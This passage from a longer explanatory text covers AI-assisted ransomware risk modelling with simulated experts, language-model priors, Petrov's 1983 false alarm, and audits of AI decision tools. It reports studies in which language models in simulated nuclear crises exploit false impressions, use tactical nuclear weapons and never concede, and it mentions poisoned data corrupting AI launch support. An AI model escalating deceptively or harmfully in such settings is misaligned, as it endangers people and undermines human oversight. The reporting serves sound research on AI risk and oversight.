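The 6.4% comes from multiplying the probabilities of nine steps, including getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%), spreading to other machines (65%) and encrypting the files (80%). The average step succeeds about 74% of the time. If every step were a tenth less likely, the chance of success would be 2.5% and the annual damage about $40 million. If every step were a tenth more likely, the figures would be 15% and about $240 million.

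Even the parts of the model that rest on data required judgement. Security companies' figures for the mean ransom payment, which came from different years and covered victims of all sizes, ranged from about $550,000 to $3.9 million. Two sources reported that about 30% of victims pay, while another company's survey suggested that more than half do. Murray and colleagues used 30% and explained why, so a reader who prefers the survey can change that number and recalculate.

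To add AI to the risk model, the researchers needed to connect what an AI can do in a test with what a criminal could do with it. They used Cybench, a benchmark of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. For each factor, they asked experts to suppose that an AI could solve a particular task and every easier one, and then to estimate the factor's new value. With ten factors and five tasks for each, every expert had to provide 50 best guesses, each with a range and a reason.

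Performance on the test is only weakly connected to some parts of the crime. For example, the chance that a victim pays depends on the company's policy and negotiation, but the experts had to estimate it from the AI's performance on Cybench, which does not test negotiation. Many said they could not generalise from Cybench performance to the chance of payment.

A computer simulation then picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated the process many times. Using one expert's values in each draw keeps a pessimist's high numbers together. Mixing values from different experts would partly cancel their differences and make the result look more certain than it is.

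Simulation also corrects a mistake that comes from multiplying best guesses. Suppose the cost of recovering from an attack is most likely $0.65 million, but could be as low as $0.3 million or as high as $1.5 million. The distribution that the researchers used for such quantities gives an average of

(0.3 + 4 × 0.65 + 1.5) / 6 = $0.73 million

because expensive attacks exceed the most likely cost by more than cheap ones fall short of it. The expected damage depends on this average, but people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value.

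The researchers assumed that criminals can use an AI without any working safeguards and that companies do not improve their defences in response. Both assumptions raise the estimated damage. Scores on one benchmark were already out of date when the researchers ran their simulations in October 2025, which lowers the estimate.

### Nine people and five simulated experts

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, with skilled forecasters leading the discussion, and worked only on the model of ransomware attacks on small companies. Covering nine models at ten AI capability levels each would have required thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues also tried simulated experts. They wrote descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them.

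The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, simulated figures that were 70% lower for the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack would make the total 37 times lower, even if both panels agreed on every probability. In the full comparison, the human experts expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

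Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues suspect that the simulated experts underestimated the total, but the human experts could equally have overestimated it. The human answers had obvious flaws. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. Another gave the same estimate for every task, however hard.

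The researchers also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This measures the experts' humility but not their accuracy, since the group's average could be wrong. Each expert counted equally, although the organisers could have put the same set of Cooke's known-answer questions to both panels, which would have given some evidence about whom to trust.

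The simulated experts made different mistakes. They sometimes predicted that an AI that could solve a harder task would help criminals less, although their instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too. The human experts became less certain as they considered more capable AI, which makes sense for systems that did not yet exist, but the simulated experts showed no such pattern.

These faults matter more for the other eight models, in which every estimate of AI's effect came from simulated experts and one person checked for implausible values. In two of those models, including the one about state espionage, AI at the level of late 2025 appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. This cut off the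 high end of the ranges and lowered their averages, which accounts for part of the reduction.

### Testing language models where the answer is known

Statisticians can use a language model's guesses more safely by treating them as priors and correcting them with data. Selby and colleagues (2025) evaluated how well language models estimate the correlation between a predictor and an outcome. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) tested whether a language model's knowledge improves predictions.

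They used linear models, which multiply each fact about a case by a weight and add the results. When there are few cases to learn from, the estimated weights are unreliable. The researchers had a language model estimate each weight and give an uncertainty for each estimate, using 100 different wordings of the request. They combined the 100 answers into a prior and compared it with an uninformative prior, which treats every weight as equally likely to be positive or negative.

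The most useful test involved predicting urinary infections in people with dementia from home sensor data, such as records of sleep and bathroom visits. The data covered 78 people and 371 urine tests for infection. They were private, so the language models could not have memorised them, as they might have memorised the four public medical datasets that the researchers also used. With a language model's prior, the predictions reached their best accuracy after about 15 urine test results. The researchers estimate that this would have saved more than six months of data collection.

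The benefit depended on the language model. For heart disease, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly returned the uninformative prior and so gave no improvement, while GPT-4-turbo and a version of DeepSeek-R1 did considerably better. All three models are now old.

Capstick and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to predict cases directly, and found that the weights implied by its predictions differed from the weights it had stated. It reliably made the kind of prediction they requested in two of the five datasets, and it updated on new cases roughly as Bayes' rule requires in only one of those two. A model's stated prior may therefore be useful even if the model doesn't use it to make forecasts.

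These results show that language models have some quantitative knowledge, but they give little support for using simulated experts in SaferAI's models. Test results in the infection study would have gradually outweighed a bad prior, whereas a risk model for a new kind of attack uses the language model's number without first correcting it against data.

### Whether five simulated experts are five opinions

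How much averaging helps depends on how far the experts share the same errors. Suppose that n experts are equally accurate and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. If ρ is 0.8, five simulated experts are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth 1.25. Nine people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 would be worth about 2.6.

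The actual correlations are unknown, because measuring them requires knowing the right answers. But all five of SaferAI's simulated experts were the same language model with different instructions, and their estimates varied less than the human ones. A second round, in which the simulated experts saw one another's answers, did not noticeably improve the estimates, though it does in most Delphi studies with people. People gain from discussion partly because they have different experience, such as investigating ransomware gangs or defending a hospital, while the simulated experts had different job descriptions but had learned from the same text.

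Five similar answers can also make a risk model's results look more certain than they should. The simulation turns disagreement between experts into a wider range of outcomes, so a panel that repeats one opinion produces a range that is too narrow.

Using models from several companies should help, though perhaps not much, because the models that Petridis and colleagues tested came from six companies and still tended to misread likelihood words in the same direction. Applying a single correction to simulated experts isn't safe either, because they may not always err in the same direction. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), an earlier study by Mueller and colleagues found that language models' ratings of scenarios were higher than people's, while SaferAI's were lower.

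Members of human panels share errors too. Cybersecurity experts read the same industry reports, and the nine who accepted SaferAI's invitation may have been those most interested in AI. Few people know both AI and a particular field of risk well, and elicitation takes weeks or months of their time. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, gives these as reasons to consider professional forecasters or simulated experts instead, provided that the simulated experts follow a structured process like the one used with humans.

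Simulated experts' estimates can correlate highly with people's and still be consistently too high or too low. This weakens the evidence from the studies that encouraged participants in the workshop, which reported high correlations between the two. If every simulated estimate were exactly a third of the human one, the correlation would be perfect, but the product of three simulated estimates would be 1/27 of the product of the human ones.

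### A disagreement that data have not settled

Better panels may still disagree. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated long-term risks and had an incentive to persuade one another. After months of argument, the median expert on AI still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

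Modest differences at several steps can multiply into a factor of eight, so a gap that large need not reflect a clash of world views. Suppose that extinction requires people to build a sufficiently powerful AI, lose control of it and then fail to stop it. Someone who gives each step a probability of 31% gets 3% overall, and someone who gives each step about 16% gets 0.4%. These two people might disagree about every step without either finding the other's estimate absurd.

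Forecasting accuracy so far doesn't settle which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on the short-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. Both had beaten educated members of the public, and both had underestimated the progress of AI. This record has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that the experts are the better guides, so anyone who trusted both groups equally before should still do so.

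Their shared mistake about AI progress is some reason to think both estimates are too low, since faster progress makes the first step in that chain more likely. But the mistake is little evidence about the later steps. Even a clear difference in short-term accuracy would not show who is better at judging a probability below 5% for something that has never happened.

More information may not help either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about the timing and risks of advanced AI. If a government's threshold for an expensive precaution is 1%, the two medians lead to opposite decisions.

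### Whether to publish such numbers

The best argument for publishing is that it shows people what they disagree about. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that one means 3% and the other 30%. If they have to put a number on every step, they may find that they agree about the break-in and differ only about how many new criminals AI will attract. In SaferAI's workshop, some experts thought AI would bring many newcomers into ransomware. Others replied that the main obstacle was never technical, citing an established gang that had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

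Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that numerical predictions can be checked against what happens. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, someone can look for the faulty assumption. They also cite aviation, where US rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to less than one per billion flight hours. A regulator cannot enforce such a limit on AI if companies describe their risks only in words.

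The objection to these models is that readers will remember the total and forget the judgements behind it. One appendix to SaferAI's cyber study gives the simulated experts' estimates of the annual damage from AI-assisted ransomware attacks on small companies. The middle 90% of outcomes run from about $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of roughly 200, yet the appendix prints both figures to a hundredth of a cent. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

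Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts of advanced AI as a way to organise scenarios rather than as precise estimates. They argue that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This approach is sensible for contingencies that clearly warrant a plan, but a government cannot prepare for everything. Sarma and colleagues advise choosing scenarios that are plausible and serious, but deciding what is plausible still requires a rough probability. Other researchers have suggested stating risks in bands that each cover about an order of magnitude, which would at least prevent comparisons as fine as $102 million against $103 million.

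Comparisons within a model are often more reliable than its total. If better backups halve the chance that encryption does lasting harm, they halve the expected damage in SaferAI's ransomware model, whatever the other numbers are. A company can use that to choose between backups and staff training even if the total is wrong by a factor of ten. However, criminals may respond to better backups by stealing data instead. Murray and colleagues suggest using their results to set priorities and to judge directions of change. But even the direction can be wrong. In the espionage model, AI seemed to reduce the damage partly because of how the simulated experts stated their ranges.

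## Missile warnings and the missing record of real attacks

Companies report ransomware attacks, so SaferAI's experts could at least start from past cases. Officers who watch for nuclear missiles have no record of real attacks to draw on, because nobody has ever fired one at a country with an early-warning system. Their many past alarms have all been false, and when a new one sounds they may have only minutes to judge whether it is real.

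### The night of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a network of Soviet satellites built to detect US missile launches by the heat of their exhaust. Shortly after midnight, a siren went off and the computer reported one launch, then four more. Petrov correctly judged the warning false. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors.

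Oko combined infrared sensors with a conventional computer program rather than AI, but its designers were proud that the computer, and not a person, assessed the signals.

The incident stayed secret until the 1990s, so most accounts of Petrov's reasoning rest on interviews he gave years later. The research institute Chatham House draws on them in a study of cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. He gave three main reasons:

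- There were too few missiles. He expected a US first strike to be massive, and these five all seemed to come from one base.
- He distrusted the system. The Soviet Union had rushed it into service, and he had spent weeks debugging its main computer. The screen gave the warning the highest level of reliability, which he found suspicious.
- Ground radar showed no missiles.

According to Physics Today, Petrov later said the first reason was his main one. The third is weaker than it sounds, because radar could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon. Forden and colleagues estimate that radar gave about 15 minutes' warning, compared with 30 from the satellites. For roughly the first 15 minutes, the radar screens would have been empty whether or not an attack was under way.

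The later claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence. He could not have launched anything, and several levels of command stood between him and anyone who could. Soviet policy was probably to launch only once an attack had begun to land, and the computer may already have sent the warning to the General Staff automatically. Chatham House thinks that if he had confirmed the warning, the leadership might have issued a preliminary command that prepared the forces to receive a launch order, which would still have been dangerous. Petrov later said he had put the odds that the warning was real at 50/50.

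### The same alarm with two different priors

An imaginary warning system shows why the odds were so hard to judge. It detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 990. By Bayes' rule, an officer who had put the chance of an attack that day at one in a million should raise it to about 0.1% after an alarm, while a colleague who had started at one in 1,000 should raise it to about 50%.

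| Chance of an attack that day, before the alarm | After an alarm, if false alarms come on one day in 1,000 | After an alarm, if false alarms come on one day in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 9% |
| One in 10,000 | 9% | 91% |
| One in 1,000 | 50% | 99% |

Someone who held the highest of these priors every day would expect an attack about every three years, so that prior makes sense only during a short crisis. Late September 1983 may have seemed like such a crisis. Soviet leaders feared a surprise strike, the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

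Engineers can improve the likelihood ratio. The Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite the next year to watch the US missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not cause false alarms in both views at once. Two systems that fail independently, each on one day in 1,000, would both give a false alarm on only one day in a million. Even then, an officer whose prior probability of an attack was one in a million would raise it to only about 50% after both systems gave an alarm. The prior is a judgement about what people in another government intend, which sensors do not measure.

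The sensors' error rates are also hard to establish. Someone would have to run a system for about 800 years without a false alarm to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that it gives a false alarm less than once in 100,000 days. The 99% detection rate could come only from missile tests and simulations, since there are no real attacks to count.

Petrov's argument about the number of missiles was also partly a judgement about American intentions. If half of all false alarms showed only a few missiles, but just one real attack in 100 began that way, seeing a few missiles would have a likelihood ratio of 1/50. An officer who had put the probability of a real attack at 50% would lower it to 2%. But some Soviet leaders feared a strike aimed at killing them before they could respond, and such a strike might need few missiles. An officer who thought that one real attack in four would begin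 with a few missiles would lower the probability only to 33%.

The probability of attack that a government should require before launching depends on what it loses by waiting. A country whose submarines and buried missiles can survive an attack can still retaliate afterwards. If launching on a false alarm is 99 times as bad as waiting during a real attack, the decision threshold is 99%, and both officers' estimates are far below that. A similar weighing of the two errors could explain why Petrov called the alarm false even though he thought the odds were even. However, *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reports that Chinese officials worry more about a warning system missing a real attack than about it raising a false alarm.

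### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet strike because simulated data from a test had entered the live warning system. Petrov's main reason for doubt would not have applied, because the screens showed the kind of attack he expected. Fighters took off, but within minutes officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

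In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip put false missile counts into the messages that NORAD sent to other command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. The counts kept changing and differed between posts, and NORAD's own sensors again showed no attack.

Both faults lay between the sensors and the screens, so a call to the people monitoring the sensors could reveal the errors. In Petrov's case, however, sunlight caused the sensors themselves to give false readings. According to Chatham House, he checked readings from other satellites, and they agreed with the warning.

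Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the American alarms in 1980, found about 150 in eighteen months that needed serious evaluation. An officer who always answered "false" without looking would have been right about all of them and had a perfect Brier score, but he would also have answered "false" to a real attack. Because the record contains no real attacks, nobody can use it to tell a good judge of alarms from someone who always says no. This applies to Petrov and to any AI that might replace him.

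### People who misjudged the target

The shooting down of the Korean airliner shows how badly human judgement can go wrong. The airliner had strayed off course into Soviet airspace near a US reconnaissance plane, and ground controllers confused the two on radar. A Soviet pilot followed the airliner and reported flashing lights, but the controllers did not change their minds. He was ordered to fire, and all 269 people on board died. These officers served in the same armed forces as Petrov and worked under the same tension.

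Petrov was also an unusual officer. He was an engineer, and was on duty only because a colleague was ill. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear expert who knew him, thought nobody had trained Petrov to accept a computer's assessment as final.

The US Army had trained its Patriot crews differently. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

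A British inquiry found that the crew who fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide and lacked the data links that would have given them a wider picture of the sky. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operators had learned to trust the software.

These crews did have a base rate. The board counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and nine attacks by Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would give 41 false alerts and nine correct ones, so only 18% of alerts would be correct. The real error rate is unknown, but a crew trained to believe every alert would be ignoring the base rate, which was the most useful number available.

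### What AI could add to a warning system

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites optimists who think AI might reduce both kinds of error in early warning. A program could compare many sensors at once and learn what sunlight on clouds looks like from examples that Russia has had decades to collect. But it would have to learn what an attack looks like from tests and simulations, which reflect their designers' ideas of how a war would begin. Programmers could also include Petrov's rule about small numbers, though an enemy who knew of it could exploit it by launching only a few missiles first.

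The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that experts have warned that false or corrupted data could "poison" an AI-supported launch decision. The 1979 test data had much the same effect on an ordinary computer, with no enemy involved.

AI could also supply the prior probability of an attack. The KGB tried something like this in the early 1980s with a computer model called VRYAN. According to a 1990 US intelligence review, it compared Soviet and American strength using about 40,000 weighted facts. KGB officers abroad were also collecting signs of a coming strike. According to Chatham House, their reports were often exaggerated and created a demand for more. A modern AI forecaster would probably estimate the prior better, but scores from forecasting tournaments are little guide to its accuracy on probabilities this small.

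### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to study how language models behave as leaders or advisers in a nuclear crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The software occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side whose action had been replaced knew this was an accident, so its opponent faced a problem much like Petrov's.

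Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and models sometimes planned to exploit the false impression their own accident had created. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 64% to 86% of their games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those cases an accident had made an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 more severe.

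GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents had come to expect restraint. In two games, GPT-5.2 launched a devastating strike just after Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats. Gemini had based its prior on GPT-5.2's actual behaviour, but only from earlier turns, when GPT-5.2 was not yet about to lose. A government that bases its prior on decades of peace similarly risks underestimating the chance of an attack in a crisis.

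The games are weaker evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in practice. The models were playing to win, and games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for a single recommendation in each of 76 escalation scenarios. Fewer than 2% of any model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons, although 8% to 22% recommended threatening to use them. Repeated turns explain part of the contrast with Payne's results, but most of the gap remains unexplained. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, roughly the length of Payne's games.

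Jensen and colleagues asked the models every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and neither in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. In otherwise identical situations, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The researchers do not call this bias, because countries do have different nuclear doctrines. The study had no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice format left out options such as asking for more information.

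The language of the prompt can change whether a model chooses to launch. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that three Claude models, given a prompt stripped of moral considerations, chose to launch 52 times in English but only five times in 180 runs in Japanese. Five models from other companies launched almost every time in every language.

These experiments measured what models do in a crisis, not whether they can tell a false alarm from a real attack, as Petrov had to.

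### What a person adds to a machine's summary

One argument against relying on human control is that a person who sees only the machine's summary has nothing to add. An officer who knows only that the screen displays "attack" can only repeat the machine's answer or depart from it at random.

Petrov's case contradicts this simple form of the argument. Nearly everything he saw that night came from the system, but he already knew that it was unreliable and had a view of how the United States would start a war. He could consider the five reported launches in light of both. The Patriot crews could also have known beforehand that friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles, but they had little time and their training discouraged them from using that knowledge. People can still judge a system's summary independently if they have knowledge from elsewhere and are free to use it.

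AI could take away that independence by shaping what the officer believes before the alarm. Suppose an AI system mistakes a military exercise for preparation for war, and its morning briefing raises her estimate of an attack that day from one in a million to one in 1,000. The same system also reads the satellite data, and because of the exercise it now classifies doubtful signals as launches, so false alarms occur on one day in 100. When the siren sounds, she still believes they occur on one day in 1,000 and concludes that the chance of an attack is 50%. With her original estimate and the correct false-alarm rate, she would have put it at about 0.01%. She has counted the exercise twice, as the radiologists did with the cloudy patch, and she could not tell this from her screen.

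### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons or of decisions to use them. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects the statements, whose wording varies in ways that matter for warning systems. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 on human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their agreement would still allow an AI to produce every estimate behind that decision. Britain, France and the United States had gone further in 2022, promising human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. In May 2026, the Trump administration repeated the commitment on informing the president.

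Judging whether an alarm is real certainly informs the decision, but no agreement defines what human involvement in that judgement would require. An officer passing on the computer's assessment might count as involvement. The Arms Control Association says the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). Most nuclear-armed states had already promised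 not to hand launch decisions to a machine, so the vote doesn't show that any of them plans to do so. But the resolution covers the whole system that carries warnings and orders, and they were less willing to accept outside demands about that system. In October 2026, India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*). That statement, too, leaves open who or what estimates the chance that an attack has begun.

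## How deployers can find and reduce these failures

Governments that promise human control over nuclear weapons have not said how anyone would verify it. But a hospital, court or ministry that uses a decision-support tool can check for many failures itself, mostly without seeing inside the tool. Large experiments support some of these checks, while others rest only on arithmetic.

Take the hospital that was deciding whether to send a nurse to Anna. Suppose it has bought a language model that reads patients' notes and estimates each patient's chance of returning within a month. As before, a visit is worthwhile if that chance is above 10%.

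### Listing the numbers before use

The hospital should start by writing down every number that affects the decision and where it came from:

| Number | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of patients return after Anna's operation | Hospital records | Counted |
| Anna has a 13% chance of returning | Language model | Modelled |
| Confusion on the phone is twice as common among patients who return | A nurse's experience | Judged |
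| A missed patient is nine times as bad as a needless visit | Hospital managers | Judged, but a value rather than a probability |

The staff can use the list to work out which number the decision depends on. If they start from the counted 6%, Anna should get a visit only if confusion is at least 1.7 times as common among patients who return as among those who don't, so the decision depends on one nurse's impression. If they start from the model's 13%, she should get a visit even if confusion is equally common in both groups.

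Each entry should also record what the number already takes into account. If the notes given to the model include the nurse's phone call, doubling the odds because of the call would count it twice.

No study seems to have tested whether making such a list improves decisions. The case for it is mostly that it is cheap.

### Changing details that should not matter

The next step is to change the inputs and see whether the answer changes. For a statistical model, the most important change is to which variables it uses, because these determine the reference class, as *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) points out.

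A supplier can test this by rebuilding the model with different settings and a different part of the data, then comparing the predictions for the same person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends this test because it works for any kind of machine learning. If equally accurate versions put Anna at 6%, 9% and 14%, the hospital shouldn't base its decision on any one of them alone. However, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that disagreement can be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, even when many good models exist. Most hospitals can't rebuild a model they have bought, so they would have to ask for this test in the contract.

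Deployers should also test whether a language model's advice changes when the same risk is worded differently. "Ninety in a hundred patients stay well" and "ten in a hundred come back" describe the same risk. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that models moved towards the riskier option when the wording stressed losses. The average shift was 0.363 on the study's scale, and it stayed the same when the researchers rewrote their fixed questions as conversation. The shift was also larger than the variation between repeated answers to one wording, and deployers should make the same comparison in their own tests. According to *Framing Matters* (2026), instructing the model to ignore the wording or to reason step by step only partly protects against this effect.

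A third test is to mention a number and see how far it pulls the estimate, an effect called anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) measures it by asking the same question after a low number and after a high one:

anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

Suppose a manager asks how many patients will return next month. She mentions 50 in one version of the question and 200 in the other, and the model answers 80 and 110. The index is about 0.23. An index of 0 would mean that the anchor had no effect, and 1 would mean that the estimate rose in proportion to the anchor. The study calculates the index separately for relevant and irrelevant anchors, because a good tool should respond to last month's total and ignore the manager's locker number. The study's title says that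 asking for several estimates does not correct anchoring in every case.

*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that higher anchors generally raised the estimates of six small, older models, though by very different amounts. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models remained easy to sway when they were unsure of an answer, even if it was right. A deployer who tests only easy questions may therefore miss the problem.

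### Checking whether the answers fit together

The simplest check of this kind is to ask for the chance that Anna returns and, in a separate session, the chance that she does not. The two should add up to 100%. Pairs from the GPT-5.1 forecaster that searched the news typically missed that total by about 22 points, but Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that current models pass almost every time when the question contains all the information they need. The hospital should therefore test the whole system, including any search. It should also test sets of three or more alternatives, because people's estimates for these add up to more than 100%, even though their estimates for an event and its opposite add up to about 100% (*Beyond Calibration*, 2026).

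Potash's own test is harder to pass. It depends on a fact that the model has to infer, such as whether Anna is taking her medicine correctly. The hospital asks for the chance that she is, and for her chance of returning in either case. These answers imply an overall figure:

P(return) = P(correct) × P(return if correct) + P(incorrect) × P(return if incorrect)

Suppose the model gives a 90% probability of correct use, a 5% probability of a return with correct use, and a 20% probability of a return without it. Together these imply a 6.5% probability of a return, but the model gave 13% when asked for that probability directly. Whether Anna gets a visit depends on which of the two estimates is used.

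Potash asked seven models such questions, using invented records for which he could calculate the right answer. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the answers from the two routes differed by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave less consistent answers. The inconsistencies remained when he reworded the questions, and longer reasoning did not reduce them.

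For every model, the direct answer was less accurate when the gap was large. With gaps above 0.5 in log-odds (Anna's is about 0.8), its average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as with gaps of 0.1 or less. Part of this is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be nearly right. But the gap doesn't show which answer is wrong. For Gemini it was usually the direct answer, and for Haiku and DeepSeek it was usually the answer built from parts. A large gap is a good reason to send the case to a person, but not a reason to prefer either number.

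*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) combines many such checks into one figure. It treats a model's probabilities as betting odds and calculates the profit someone could guarantee by betting against them. For one stock, a model assigned a probability of 40.0% to a small fall, 38.3% to a small rise and 81.7% to either. The first two add up to only 78.3%, so a gambler who bets on each outcome separately and against the two combined wins about 1% of the money staked, whatever the stock does.

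The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold among their 15 models, and the models with less of it also tended to forecast better. They then tried variations on one model, GPT-OSS-120B:

- Adding "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made its probabilities less consistent. A note that the user's gut feeling was 70% had one of the largest effects, and irrelevant notes could raise the guaranteed profit about tenfold.
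- Supplying the base rates made the answers more consistent, but telling the model to count past outcomes itself and then adjust made them much less so.
- Asking all 14 questions in one message removed nearly all the inconsistency. A hospital that tests its tool this way could get a reassuring result that does not apply to staff who ask one question at a time.
- Averaging repeated answers helped little, because 95% of them were identical across five runs.

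These variations cover one model and one subject, so a deployer should repeat them and not assume the same results.

Consistency checks can help a buyer choose between tools before any outcomes are known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared ten checks with later Brier scores. Some checks involving conditional probabilities correlated with accuracy at above 0.9. But when the researchers forced a forecaster's answers to be consistent, its accuracy did not improve.

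### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Once the tool is in use, the hospital should log each forecast before the outcome is known, along with the tool's version, the nurse's own estimate and the decision. For forecasts of world events, the log should also include any market price the tool could see, since a tool can score well by copying it.

Deployers should first compare forecasts with the base rate. The hospital would need about 400 outcomes to have a good chance of showing from Brier scores that even the forecaster who correctly sorted patients into groups with risks of 2% and 18% did better than someone who said 10% for everybody.

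Finding out whether a stated probability is badly wrong can take far longer. If the tool states p₀ and the true rate is p₁, the number of cases needed is roughly

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of accusing an accurate tool to 5%, the usual significance level. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching an inaccurate one, which statisticians call 80% power. In each row of the table, the true rate is twice the stated one:

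| Stated rate | True rate | Cases needed | Events expected at the stated rate | Events expected at the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 85 | 9 | 17 |
| 1% | 2% | about 980 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 9,900 | 10 | 20 |

The number of events needed hardly changes, but the time it takes to collect them varies widely. A hotline with 14,000 reports a year would have 9,900 cases in under nine months, while a ministry that made 30 forecasts of attacks a year would need 330 years.

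When a supplier updates the tool, results from the old version may not apply to the new one. Acting on the forecasts also changes the outcomes. If nurse visits work, the patients with the highest forecasts will return less often than the tool predicted, so an accurate tool will look too pessimistic. For a few patients near the threshold, the hospital could decide at random who gets a visit and see how often the others return, but a court could hardly decide detention this way.

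### Auditing the overrides

An override audit checks whether people improve the result when they override the tool's recommendations. There seems to be no tested procedure for running one, but the studies of judges suggest what it should include.

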